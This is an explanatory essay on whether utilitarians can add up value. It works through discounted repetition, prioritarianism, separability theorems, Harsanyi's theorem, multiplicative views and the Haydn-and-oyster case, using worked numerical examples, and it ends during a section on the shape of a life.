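# Whether the value of repeated and combined goods can be added up: non-additive value functions in utilitarian ethics

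## What does it mean to add up value?

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that rank outcomes by how good they are for everyone in them. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick arguably did this by adding up each person's good and ranking outcomes with larger sums as better. Adding in this way assumes that what one life or experience contributes does not depend on which others exist. Some philosophers reject that assumption. They hold, for instance, that a good counts for less when it repeats one that already exists, and they have proposed other functions to replace the sum.

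Suppose a person plays a song twice and gets 10 units of pleasure from the first hearing. Three claims about the second hearing are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Pleasure of first hearing | Pleasure of second hearing | What the two add to the life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading pleasure | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Discounted repetition | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Full value | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Value can still be added up when pleasure fades. If a listener gets 10 units of pleasure from the first hearing and 6 from the second, the total is 16. If both hearings give 10 units and count in full, the total is 20. Only discounted repetition conflicts with adding, because the listener gets 20 units of pleasure but their life is better by only 16.

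Ordinary experience is poor evidence that repeated goods count for less, because the pleasure itself usually fades with repetition. Defenders of the claim have to separate it from this fading. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, holds an extreme version, on which a pleasure that brings nothing qualitatively new adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes. He grants that a person who listens only to the Beatles will soon enjoy them less, but he treats this as a separate reason to want variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, asks readers to imagine reliving one best possible experience endlessly, without ever feeling bored, and to consider whether they would still prefer a variety of slightly lesser ones, a preference that fading pleasure could not explain.

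### Diminishing returns from bread and money

The same confusion arises over material goods. Suppose a first loaf of bread raises a hungry person's welfare by 10 units and a second raises it by only 4. Giving two loaves to Ann produces 14 units of welfare, while giving one each to Ann and Ben produces 20, so a utilitarian who simply adds up welfare will prefer sharing. Bread has diminishing returns, but each unit of welfare counts the same whether it comes from a first loaf or a second.

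Money works the same way. Daniel Bernoulli showed in 1738 that $100 for sure may be better for a person than an even chance of $0 or $200. If welfare goes up with the square root of money, the sure $100 gives 10 units of welfare, while the gamble gives either nothing or about 14, an average of about 7. Broome points out in *Lessons from economics* that for Bernoulli each extra dollar adds less to a person's good, but the good itself is not discounted. "Welfare" is a clearer name for this good than "utility", which Broome advises against because economists also use it for any number that represents a person's preferences.

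One can also hold that welfare itself has diminishing value, but this is a further, moral claim, which no fact about how people respond to bread or money could make true or false. Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?* (1991), distinguished this claim from the one about resources. Utilitarians often want to move resources to the worse off because the worse off usually gain more from them. This is an empirical generalisation, and where a better-off person would gain more, utilitarians would give the resources to that person. On what Parfit called the Priority View, now usually known as prioritarianism, a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is.

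There is some evidence that people move from the claim that extra money adds less welfare to the claim that extra welfare matters less. In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (Greene and Baron 2001), subjects judged distributions of money or life expectancy and were less sensitive to changes at the high end of the scale. They also rated how good the individual outcomes were. When Greene and Baron then described the distributions using such ratings instead of dollars or years, subjects were again less sensitive to changes at the high end, although the ratings already accounted for the first decline. The feeling that extra welfare matters less may therefore be a habit learned from money, so it is not enough on its own to support discounting welfare.

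### The basic terms

*Welfare* is a number representing how good a life or experience is for the one who has it. A life at 8 is better for the person living it than a life at 5. Adding these numbers makes sense only if they are comparable between people and zero is a meaningful point on the scale. Most of the literature accepts both assumptions.

A *value function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with better outcomes getting higher numbers. *Aggregation* means combining the values of several items into the value of the whole, by any rule. For example, if an outcome contains two lives with values of 4 and 9, we could aggregate them by adding the values, which gives 13, multiplying them, which gives 36, or adding their square roots, which gives 5.

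A value function is *additive* when it is a sum of contributions, one from each item, and each contribution depends only on that item. The sum of the square roots of welfare is additive, because a life at 9 contributes 3 whatever the other life is like. Additive functions therefore include more than the plain sum of welfare, and a prioritarian can use square roots to favour the worse off and still have an additive function. The product of the two welfare levels is not additive, because raising one life from 4 to 5 adds 9 to the product if the other life is at 9, but adds 1 if the other life is at 1.

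*Marginal value* is the value that one more item adds to what already exists. Suppose that a life with welfare 5 is added to a single existing life. If value is a plain sum, the new life's marginal value is 5, whatever the welfare of the existing life. If outcomes are ranked by average welfare, its marginal value is −1.5 when the existing life is at 8, because the average falls to 6.5, and +1.5 when the existing life is at 2. A ranking is *separable* when the items common to two outcomes never affect which of the two is better. The averaging view violates separability because the existing life is common to both outcomes, yet its welfare determines whether adding the new life makes things better or worse.

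The last two terms describe the shape of a function. A function is *concave* when its increases shrink as its input grows. If value is the square root of total welfare, one experience worth 50 gives a value of about 7.1, and a second raises it to 10, an increase of only 2.9. A function is *bounded* when it always stays between two fixed numbers. If value is T/(T + 10), where T is total welfare and is never negative, one experience worth 10 gives a value of 1/2, two give 2/3, and no number of them gives 1. Both functions are concave, but only the second is bounded, because the square root can grow without limit.

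With only two items, a concave value function may be hard to distinguish from a linear one. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill proposes that near-duplicates of an experience add less and less value, with the total tending towards a bound, but that the second copy still adds almost as much as the first. Being sure that two blissful experiences are nearly twice as good as one therefore does not rule out a concave function.

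None of these terms applies until someone specifies the items. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a tenant who scores two flats on location, size and cost. The suburban flat wins by 0 to −2. The tenant then adds rows for the short commute and later mornings that come with a central location. The central flat now wins by 0 to −2, but only because location counts three times. Whether a rule is additive can also depend on the choice of items. In the song example, a rule that gives 16 for two hearings is not additive over hearings, since what the second adds depends on the first. It can still be additive over songs, if each song's contribution depends only on how often the person hears that song.

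### A ranking and a measure of distance

A value function ranks outcomes, and it may also measure how much better one is than another. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call these the ordinal and the cardinal facts, and describe the cardinal reading as natural but optional. Many functions can give the same ranking. For lives with positive welfare, the product of two welfare levels ranks pairs of lives exactly as the sum of their logarithms does, so the ranking has an additive representation even though the product is not an additive function.

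Whether extra people add diminishing value can depend on the scale used to measure value. Suppose n people exist, all equally well off, and the value of the outcome is n/(n + 1). The values run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, so each new person seems to add less than the one before. Replacing every value v with v/(1 − v) gives 1, 2, 3, so each person now adds the same amount, but the order of the outcomes is unchanged. Broome uses a similar rescaling to answer Parfit's objection that certain rankings of populations give extra people diminishing value. He shows that, for such a ranking, one can choose a scale on which each added person counts equally until the population reaches a trillion trillion. He concludes that it is safer to start with the ranking of outcomes from better to worse and treat the numbers as a way of representing it.

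Distances do matter once there is risk. If the choice is between a total welfare of 36 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, averaging the totals favours the gamble, 50 to 36, but averaging their square roots favours certainty, 6 to 5. This happens even though the total and its square root rank every pair of certain outcomes the same way.

Even with scales this flexible, discounting repetition is more than a choice of units. Suppose song A gives 10 units of pleasure at every hearing and song B gives 8, but a repeat of either counts for only 60 per cent of its pleasure.

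| Two hearings | Value at full count | Value with repeats discounted |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 20 | 16 |
| A and B | 18 | 18 |
| B and B | 16 | 12.8 |

The two columns rank the pairs differently, and no change of scale can alter a ranking. No additive function over hearings can reproduce the discounted column either. That column ranks one hearing each of A and B above two hearings of either song, so a hearing of each song would have to contribute more than a hearing of the other, which is impossible. Separability fails again because which song is better to play depends on the hearing that the two outcomes share.

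### The total view

A *population axiology* is a theory of which populations are better than which, when their size and members may differ. The simplest is the *total view*: one population is better than another exactly when its sum of welfare is greater. For a population X of n lives with welfare levels w₁ to wₙ,

V(X) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Adding the welfare of two lives at level 5 and three lives at level 2 gives a total of 16. The average view, which is not additive, divides this total by the number of lives, so it assigns the same population a value of 3.2.

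Tarsney and Thomas use an example to show that the total and average views can rank the same options differently. Ten billion people exist, all at welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2. Another leaves them as they are and creates n new people at 1.5. On the total view, the first option is worth 20 billion and the second is worth 10 billion plus 1.5n, so creating people is better once n exceeds about 6.7 billion. On the average view, the first option is better however large n is, because it gives an average of 2, while the second keeps the average below 1.5.

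### What "coherently specified" may ask for

The question of whether utilitarians can specify their aggregation rule coherently may involve any of three demands, and a rule can meet one but fail another.

One demand on a value function is that it give every outcome a definite value. The average view fails to do this for a world with nobody in it, where the average would be zero divided by zero, and Tarsney and Thomas set such worlds aside for this reason. The total view gives the empty world a value of 0, but, as Forethought's draft notes, it gives no definite total for a world with infinitely many beings at +2 and infinitely many at −1.

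A different requirement is consistency. No outcome should be better than itself, and if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X should be better than Z. Any value function meets this requirement for the outcomes it covers, because numbers are ordered in the same way. But some consistent rankings cannot be represented by any value function. The ranking known as leximin compares the worst-off people in two outcomes first, and compares the second worst-off only if the worst-off are level. It ranks lives at 3 and 5 above lives at 2 and 1,000, and lives at 3 and 9 above both. Broome points out that leximin is a good ordering although no value function can represent it. Other philosophers accept rankings with gaps, where two outcomes are not equally good but neither is better. Such a ranking may be consistent, but a single value function cannot express the gaps.

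A value function can be consistent without being additive. For three people with positive welfare, Broome considers the sum of the products of their welfare taken in pairs, w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃. If the third person is at 1, this function ranks the other two at 4 and 4 above the other two at 2 and 7, by 24 to 23. If the third person is at 3, it ranks 2 and 7 higher, by 41 to 40. The function violates separability, but its rankings are consistent because it assigns each such outcome a number. The theorems that derive addition therefore need premises beyond consistency.

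The remaining demand is that a value function fit considered moral judgements. A function that scores each finite world by its total welfare with the sign reversed is definite and consistent, but it ranks a world of torment above a world of joy. The total view also meets the first two demands for finite populations, but many philosophers reject it because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. This conflict doesn't settle whether to reject the function or revise the judgement. MacAskill thinks the arguments for the total view are fairly strong, but he looked for a replacement because he finds several of its implications very hard to believe.

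## What must be true for value to be additive?

A ranking can be consistent without being additive, so adding up value requires a further premise. We might find that premise by looking at a quantity we already know how to add, such as length.

### Adding welfare as we add lengths

We can add lengths because we can join two rods end to end, and the length of the joined rod is the sum of the two. Many measurements can't be added this way. On the Mohs scale of hardness, diamond scores 10, topaz 8 and gypsum 2, but diamond's hardness is not in any sense the sum of topaz's and gypsum's. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks whether welfare is more like length or hardness in this respect.

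The standard test for additivity is *extensive measurement*. It requires a set of objects, a way of comparing them, and an operation that joins any two into a third. The comparison and the operation must together satisfy five axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires of rods |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | If a is no shorter than b, and b is no shorter than c, then a is no shorter than c. |
| Completeness | Of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other. |
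| Weak associativity | Joining a to the rod b-and-c gives the same length as joining the rod a-and-b to c. |
| Independence | Joining the same rod to both a and b never changes which is longer. |
| Archimedean | If a is longer than b, then for any c and d, some number of copies of a joined to c is at least as long as the same number of copies of b joined to d. |

The Archimedean axiom rules out rods that are infinitely longer than others. If and only if all five axioms hold, we can number the rods so that longer rods get higher numbers and a joined rod gets the sum of its parts' numbers. Choosing a unit then fixes every number, so the scale is a *ratio scale*, on which twice the number means twice the length.

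Experiences seem suited to this treatment because one can follow another in time. *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) describes such a scale for episodes of pleasure, with an episode of no duration as its natural zero. The order of episodes does not affect their total. Most people's preference for eating the starter before the dessert may seem to conflict with this, but a follower of Bentham can reply that reordering the courses changes how much pleasure each one gives.

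However, the axioms rule out discounting repeats. If values add when experiences are joined, two copies of an experience are worth exactly twice as much as one. In the earlier song example, where repeats are discounted, one hearing of A is better than one of B. But hearing A twice is worth 16, while hearing A and then B is worth 18. Adding the same hearing of A to both options has reversed their order, which violates independence. Someone who wants to measure the value of experiences as we measure rods must therefore already believe that a repeated good counts in full.

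Adding up the welfare of different people is harder still, because it isn't obvious what it would mean to join two lives. Nebel considers joining lives side by side, joining them one after another, and several other operations. He finds that each commits us to controversial claims about what is good, and he remains unsure whether a sum of welfare exists.

The zero point also matters when we compare totals for populations of different sizes. Suppose one outcome has two lives at 5 and another has three lives at 3. The first has the larger total, 10 to 9. If we move the zero so that every life scores 5 more, the totals become 20 and 24, and the second is larger. We can put the zero of a temperature scale wherever we like, but these totals need a zero at which a life really has no welfare. Philosophers have suggested, for instance, the value of never existing, or the level at which an extra life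 makes the world neither better nor worse. Nebel points out that calling one of these levels zero does not show that a life at that level has no welfare.

### Separability

Another argument for additivity starts from the ranking of outcomes and doesn't involve joining lives. It relies on separability, the condition that which option is better never depends on people the choice doesn't affect. Some philosophers reject this condition, but additivity follows from it with surprisingly few further assumptions.

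*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the condition. A ranking is *weakly separable* if it meets the condition whenever two outcomes differ in only one component, such as one person's welfare. It is *strongly separable* if it meets the condition however many components differ. Broome's sum of pairwise products is weakly separable for positive welfare, because raising one person's welfare is always an improvement, but the earlier example showed that it is not strongly separable.

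In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that if at least three components matter, a complete and transitive ranking has an additive representation exactly when it is strongly separable. When the components can take a continuous range of values, the ranking must also be continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes in welfare cannot cause sudden jumps. Leximin shows why continuity is necessary. It is strongly separable, as Broome notes, but no value function can represent it, because the smallest loss to the worst-off person outweighs any gain to the others.

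With only two people, separability is too easy to satisfy to guarantee that value is additive. Suppose we value an outcome by adding Ann's and Bob's welfare and then adding the lower of the two again. This rule is separable, because a gain to either person makes the outcome better whatever the other's welfare. But it is not additive, because a gain to Ann counts for more when she is worse off than Bob.

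| Ann and Bob | Value | Ann and Bob | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6 | 2 and 2 | 6 |
| 2 and 4 | 8 | 6 and 1 | 8 |
| 4 and 4 | 12 | 6 and 2 | 10 |

This ranking is separable, because if Bob's welfare is the same in two outcomes, the better one is always the one in which Ann has more, and vice versa. But no additive function can represent it. Write A(4) for what Ann contributes at level 4, B(1) for what Bob contributes at level 1, and so on. The ties in the first two rows give

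A(4) + B(1) = A(2) + B(2) and A(2) + B(4) = A(6) + B(1).

Adding these equations and cancelling the terms common to both sides gives A(4) + B(4) = A(6) + B(2). So the outcomes in the last row would have to be equally good, but they are not. For two components, additivity requires a stronger condition, *double cancellation*, which rules out this pattern.

Adding a third person makes the rule violate separability. Suppose Cat joins Ann and Bob, and the rule still adds everyone's welfare and then adds the lowest level again. If Cat is at 10, having Ann at 4 and Bob at 1 ties with having both at 2, by 16 to 16. If Cat is at 0, the first option is better, by 5 to 4. The ranking of Ann and Bob's levels now depends on Cat's level, so the rule no longer meets the conditions of Debreu's theorem.

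A third person also lets us construct the numbers that we add, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. We start with a small piece of apple for Ann, then find amounts of banana for Bob and coconut for Cat that would each do exactly as much good. We can then take the banana from Bob and give Ann the apple, then take the apple from Ann and give Cat the coconut, and the outcome is as good as before. Separability guarantees that each exchange leaves the outcome equally good, however much the third person already has. By repeating such exchanges, we can move everyone's holdings to one person and compare outcomes by counting equal steps.

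The economist W. M. Gorman showed in 1968 that we need not check separability for every group of components. If two overlapping groups are each separable, and neither contains the other, then so are their union, their overlap and the parts they don't share. This holds for continuous rankings in which every component matters. For the days of a week, we can check the six pairs of neighbouring days instead of all 126 groups that leave out at least one day.

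Ordinary preferences can fail even this smaller test. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person who likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. Their preference between wine on Tuesday and wine on Wednesday may depend on whether they had some on Monday. The book suggests that such a person also cares about the pattern across days, which a list of what happens on each day leaves out.

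Bader observes in *Person-affecting utilitarianism* that the additive formula fixes only the form of a value function and leaves open what kind of value we are adding. If welfare is good for a person, we still need a function that converts it into a contribution to the goodness of the outcome. Utilitarians use a linear function and prioritarians use a concave one, but both then add up the contributions.

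### When the number of people varies

Debreu's theorem applies only to outcomes with the same number of components, so it cannot rank populations of different sizes. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson extended it by applying separability to existence. Under their condition, adding the same people to two populations, at the same welfare levels, never changes which is better. They also assumed that the ranking is continuous and impartial between people, that more welfare for any existing person is better, and that at least one population could gain a person at some welfare level without becoming better or worse.

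Suppose that adding a life at welfare level c makes some population neither better nor worse. Since the other people's existence and welfare cannot affect this, an extra life at c must be neutral in every population. This lets us compare populations of different sizes. Take two lives at 8 and three lives at 6, and suppose that c is 3. Adding a life at 3 to the pair doesn't change its value, so we can compare lives at 8, 8 and 3 with lives at 6, 6 and 6. If we add up plain welfare, the pair is better, by 19 to 18. If c is 0, the three lives are better, by 18 to 16.

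The general form of the value function is

V = [g(w₁) − g(c)] + … + [g(wₙ) − g(c)],

where g is an increasing function. Rankings of this form are *critical-level* views, and c is the critical level. The total view is the special case in which c is zero and g is a straight line. When c is above zero, a life between zero and c is good for the person who lives it but makes the population worse.

Separability therefore determines the form of the theory but not the critical level. In *Extensive measurement in social choice* (2024), Nebel remarks that none of the characterisations by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson singles out the total view, but his own theorem does. It assumes that each person's welfare and the overall goodness of outcomes both satisfy the axioms used for measuring the lengths of rods. Adding an impartiality condition, a weak Pareto principle and a condition adapted from Kenneth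 Arrow's work on voting leaves only the total view. But anyone who doubts that welfare is like length will doubt that it satisfies these axioms.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi derived addition in 1955 from premises about risk. None of them mentions adding up welfare.

- *Individual expected utility.* For each person, we can give outcomes numbers, called utilities, such that one gamble is better than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
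- *Social expected utility.* The same holds for which gambles are better overall.
- *Pareto.* If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

To see how these lead to a sum, suppose that Ann may get an apple and Bob a strawberry, and that the worst result for either is a coconut. Let V be overall value, with V at 0 when both get coconuts. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two coin flips. In the joint flip, heads gives both people their fruit and tails gives both a coconut. In the split flip, heads gives only Ann her fruit and tails gives only Bob his. Each person has an even chance of their fruit in either flip, so the Pareto condition makes the flips equally good. Social expected utility then gives

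½V(apple, strawberry) = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry).

Doubling both sides, the value of the two benefits together is the sum of their values apart. When only Ann's result varies, the Pareto condition also requires overall value to follow her utility. Suppose an apple is as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, her favourite, and otherwise a coconut. Her apple then contributes 0.6 of whatever a banana for her would contribute. Overall value is therefore a weighted sum,

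V = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Bob's weight × Bob's utility).

The weights depend on the units of each person's utility. If we can compare people's welfare, and if swapping two people's welfare levels leaves an outcome equally good, we can use the same utility function for everyone and drop the weights.

The two flips also show that anyone who discounts duplicates across people must give up either the Pareto condition or social expected utility. Suppose Ann and Bob may have identical experiences, and that one such experience is worth 10 but two are worth only 16. The joint flip then has an expected value of 8, half of 16, while the split flip guarantees 10, even though each person has the same chance of the experience in both.

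### Thirty-six each, or a coin flip

Suppose two people can either have welfare of 36 each for certain or flip a coin that gives 100 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each person's expected welfare from the flip is 50. A prioritarian who adds the square roots of welfare values the certain outcome at 6 + 6 = 12 and the flip at 10 + 0 = 10, however the coin lands. If expected welfare measures how good a gamble is for a person, the flip is better for both people but worse overall, which violates the Pareto condition.

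One reason to violate the condition is that everybody knows the final pattern of welfare beforehand. One person will have 100 and the other will have 0, and the only uncertainty is who will have which. If that pattern is worse than 36 each, it can seem odd to choose it because neither person yet knows which amount they will get. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz recommends giving up the condition. As Broome describes his view, weighing a person's possible gains and losses to find what is better for them differs from weighing them to find what is better overall.

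A prioritarian can instead take the square root of each person's expected welfare. The flip is worth √50 + √50, or about 14.1, and comes out better. This satisfies the Pareto condition but violates social expected utility, because the flip is worth 14.1 although both of its possible results are worth 10. David McCarthy has developed a view of this kind. Peter Diamond had already argued in 1967 that social expected utility is too strict. If only one of two people can have some good, it may be better to flip a coin than to give it to either outright, because a flip gives both a fair chance.

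We can also keep the square roots and all three premises if risk to welfare is bad for people, so that a gamble's value for someone depends on the average square root of their welfare. The flip then gives each person 5, the average of 10 and 0, compared with 6 for certainty. It is worse for both people, so by the Pareto condition it is worse overall, as the prioritarian holds.

| Where the square root applies | 36 each for certain | Coin flip | Premise it breaks |
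|---|---|---|---|
| To final welfare, in judging what is better overall | 12 | 10 | Pareto |
| To each person's expected welfare | 12 | 14.1 | Social expected utility |
| To final welfare, overall and for each person | 12 | 10 | None |

If people's good is instead neutral about risk to welfare, Harsanyi's premises rule out valuing equality. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a short argument for this, which also applies to the numbers here. The flip gives each person an expected 50, so by the Pareto condition it is as good as 50 each for certain. Its two possible results are equally good, so by social expected utility it is also as good as either of them. Giving 100 to one person and 0 to the other must then be as good as giving both 50.

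The theorem thus ties the badness of inequality to the badness of risk. Broome calls this surprising, because inequality raises questions of fairness between people and a gamble with one person's welfare does not. The link is easier to see in another of Harsanyi's arguments, in which an impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone. To this observer, an outcome with one person at 100 and another at 0 is an even gamble between 100 and 0, so the observer's attitude to risk determines how they judge inequality.

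### Does the theorem add up welfare?

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that its utilities only represent preferences between gambles and need not measure welfare. If a person's utility is the square root of their welfare, adding utilities gives a prioritarian ranking. Kenneth Arrow had made a similar point in 1951. We could replace every utility with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so that behaviour gives us no reason to think that one scale measures welfare and the other does not.

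Broome thinks that Harsanyi had no good answer to this, and that economists' use of "utility" in two senses misled him. But Broome offers a better answer on Harsanyi's behalf. Suppose that 36 for certain is better for someone than an even chance of 100 or 0. The possible loss of 36 then counts for more in the gamble than the possible gain of 64. We might conclude that the loss is really the larger amount of welfare, and that the true levels are more like 0, 6 and 10.

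Broome admits that this argument is weak on its own, since the gamble may be worse simply because risk is bad. He thinks Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it. The same utilities determine both how one person's possible gains weigh against their possible losses and how one person's gains weigh against another's losses. It is plausible that utilities which determine both also measure amounts of welfare. Prioritarians can disagree, but then they need another account of what an amount of welfare is.

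Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several candidate scoring methods, some of which assume addition from the start. One scores a state of health at 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in a good state, which assumes that the value of years adds up within a life. Another measures how much pleasure it would take to match a given life without achievement, which assumes that pleasure and achievement contribute independently. A more neutral method compares exchanges, so that an outcome scores ½ if moving up to it from a neutral outcome is as good as moving from it to a good one. This gives prioritarians a reply to Broome, provided that people can compare such exchanges directly.

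The dispute is about what to add. A prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises still has a separable ranking, so the Sen–Weymark objection does not support non-separable value functions.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Skyrms and Narens draw a different conclusion from the problem of measurement, that pleasures can be meaningfully multiplied but not added. On their account, each person's pleasure has a natural zero but no natural unit, and we have no way to compare Peter's units with Paul's. They argue that a way of combining pleasures is meaningful only if it ranks outcomes the same way whatever unit we choose for each person. Changing one person's unit can change which outcome has the larger sum, but not which has the larger product.

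| | Peter | Paul | Sum | Product | Sum with Peter's numbers × 100 | Product with Peter's numbers × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 502 | 1,000 |
| Option B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 403 | 1,200 |

Changing Peter's units makes A's sum higher than B's when the two were equal before, but B has the higher product either way. Multiplying is also somewhat like prioritarianism, because it gives more weight to gains for the worse off. If Adam and Eve can have either 1 and 20 or 5 and 5, the unequal option has the higher sum (21 to 10), but the equal option has the higher product (25 to 20).

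The method has serious limits, most of which Skyrms and Narens point out themselves. Multiplying two pains gives a positive number, so they multiply the sizes of the pains and put a minus sign in front. This reverses the preference for equality, since pains of 1 and 20 come out better than pains of 5 and 5. Skyrms and Narens find no sensible rule for cases where some people have net pleasure and others net pain. They also can't compare populations of different sizes, because whether an added life raises or lowers the product depends on the units. Adding a life at 2 doubles the product and adding a life at ½ halves it, but a change of units can turn either number into the other.

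Risk causes the same problem for products as for square roots. Suppose Adam's pleasure from options A, B and C is 1, 3 and 5, and Eve's is 5, 3 and 1. The products are 5, 9 and 5. A coin flip between A and C gives each person an expected pleasure of 3, the same as B. If a planner multiplies first and then averages, the flip is worth 5, so B is better even though both people are indifferent, which violates the Pareto condition. If the planner averages each person's pleasure first and then multiplies, the flip is worth 9 even though both of its possible results are worth 5, which violates social expected utility.

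The argument against sums is also open to question. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that a standard framework for such arguments does not distinguish a real change in people's welfare from a change in the scale that measures it. If Peter's number goes from 5 to 500, he may have become a hundred times happier, or we may have changed units, as from metres to centimetres. If we changed units, we can divide his new number by 100 before adding.

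That reply works only if Peter's and Paul's units have some fixed relation. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define people's utilities as comparable when they share a common unit, and study when such a unit exists. If one does, the main reason for multiplying disappears. Multiplying positive numbers also ranks outcomes the same way as adding their logarithms, so it doesn't avoid separability when outcomes are certain.

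### The logarithm of a total

Suppose the value of an outcome is log T, where T is total welfare and is always positive. This is the logarithm of a sum, which behaves differently from a sum of logarithms. Like the square root of the total, it ranks outcomes the same way as the total view when they are certain, but it ranks gambles differently. With logarithms to base 10, an even chance of a total of 10 or 100 has an average value of 1.5, while a certain total of 40 has a value of about 1.6. This function therefore ranks the certain total higher, whereas the total view ranks the gamble higher because its average total is 55.

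A prioritarian could reconcile square roots with Harsanyi's premises by supposing that risk is bad for people, but no such supposition works here. Suppose Ann gets either 40 for certain or an even chance of 10 or 100, and Bob's welfare is the same whatever happens.

| Bob's welfare | Total if Ann gets 40 | Certain total that would be as good as the gamble | Better option by log T |
|---|---|---|---|
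| 0 | 40 | about 32 | Certainty |
| 900 | 940 | about 954 | Gamble |

The choice doesn't affect Bob, so by the Pareto condition the option that is better for Ann must be better overall. If her good doesn't depend on Bob's welfare, the same option is better for her in both rows. But log T ranks the certain option higher in one row and the gamble higher in the other, so it violates the Pareto condition whatever Ann's attitude to risk.

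## Is the same good worth less the second time in one life?

Unlike discounting duplicates across people, discounting repetition within one life is consistent with all of Harsanyi's premises. They leave open whether hearing a song twice makes Ann's life better by 20 or by 16.

### Haydn and the oyster

In 1927 the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature that, like an oyster, has very little consciousness and feels slightly more pleasure than pain. He argued that if it lived long enough, its life would have more value than an excellent life of any fixed length.

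In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp turned the case into a choice. A soul in heaven can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, popular and cheerful, and will die at 77. Or it can live for as long as it likes as an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces the passage.

Suppose Haydn's welfare is 100 units a year and the oyster's is 0.01. Haydn's life then totals 77 × 100 = 7,700 units. The oyster reaches that total after 7,700 ÷ 0.01 = 770,000 years, so anyone who ranks lives by total welfare must prefer the oyster's life if it lasts longer than that. Lowering the oyster's yearly welfare only delays this result. At 0.0001 units a year, its total passes Haydn's after 77 million years.

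These figures measure time by the clock. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, asks whether we should use the felt length of an experience instead. If a year felt like a minute to the oyster, its life would still overtake Haydn's, but only after about 400 billion years.

Bramble discusses a similar case, Fred Feldman's story of Porky, who lives happily in a pigsty on bodily pleasures alone and never gets bored or lonely. Bramble thinks that Porky's life is not high in welfare however long it lasts, partly because the pleasures of love, learning and art are more pleasurable than bodily ones. But this only lowers Porky's welfare per year, so a long enough life would make up for it. Bramble also thinks that pure repeats add nothing and that bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, which would limit how much Porky's life can be worth. Chris Heathwood objected that Porky could keep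 moving to new farms and trying new activities. Bramble replies that most of these would be new ways of getting the same pleasures.

A milder discount can also limit the total value of the oyster's life, such as one where each year is worth a fixed fraction of the year before. But the limit may be too high.

| Share of the previous year's value | Limit on the value of the oyster's life |
|---|---|
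| 99% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 10,000 |

With the mildest discount, the oyster's total value still overtakes Haydn's 7,700 after about 1.5 million years. Discounting avoids this result only if the oyster's total value has a limit below the value of Haydn's life.

We can also prefer Haydn's life without discounting repetition. Kraut (2024) thinks McTaggart overlooked the possibility that enough distinctively human goods are better than any amount of the oyster's lower goods. This view violates the Archimedean axiom from the theory of measurement, since no number of oyster years can match Haydn's life, but it is compatible with repeated goods counting in full. In the chapter *Well-Being and Time*, Kraut holds that goods do not lose value over time, and that we should judge a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad. So the oyster case is a reason to doubt that we can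 simply add up welfare, but it doesn't show that repetition makes goods worth less.

### Wholes and their parts

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 for the principle of *organic unities*, which states that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of a painting that is good because its two halves contrast. Neither half contains any contrast, so neither has this value on its own.

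Moore thought that a part keeps its own value wherever it occurs, while the whole may have some further value, good or bad. Two hearings of a song could then be worth 10 + 10 − 4 = 16. His principle applies to wholes made of moments, objects or anything else, so he denies that the values of the parts always add up to the value of the whole. But this further value could also be zero or positive, so the principle allows that a second hearing adds less than the first but gives us no reason to think it does.

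Shelly Kagan's "additive fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that a moral factor has the same effect whatever other factors are present. In 1975 James Rachels compared a man who drowns his cousin with a man who finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two seem equally wrong, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in euthanasia either. As Brown explains, Kagan (1988) objected in *The additive fallacy* that arguments like this covertly rely on additivity. A factor that makes no difference in one case may make a large difference in another.

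It's easy to make the same mistake about repetition. If hearing a song is worth 10 in a life without music, it doesn't follow that hearing it is also worth 10 in a life that already contains the song, even if it feels exactly the same. That inference assumes that the value of a hearing can't depend on the rest of the life, which is the point in dispute. Kagan objects to taking additivity for granted, but this doesn't rule out adding up the value of moments or lives if someone can give an independent argument for doing so.

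### The shape of a life

Suppose one life has four stages, with welfare of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another has the same stages in reverse. Both total 20, but David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), thinks most people would judge the improving life to be better. He argues that this judgement is reasonable, though he doesn't insist that it is right. If a life's value were the sum of its moments, the judgement would have to be false.

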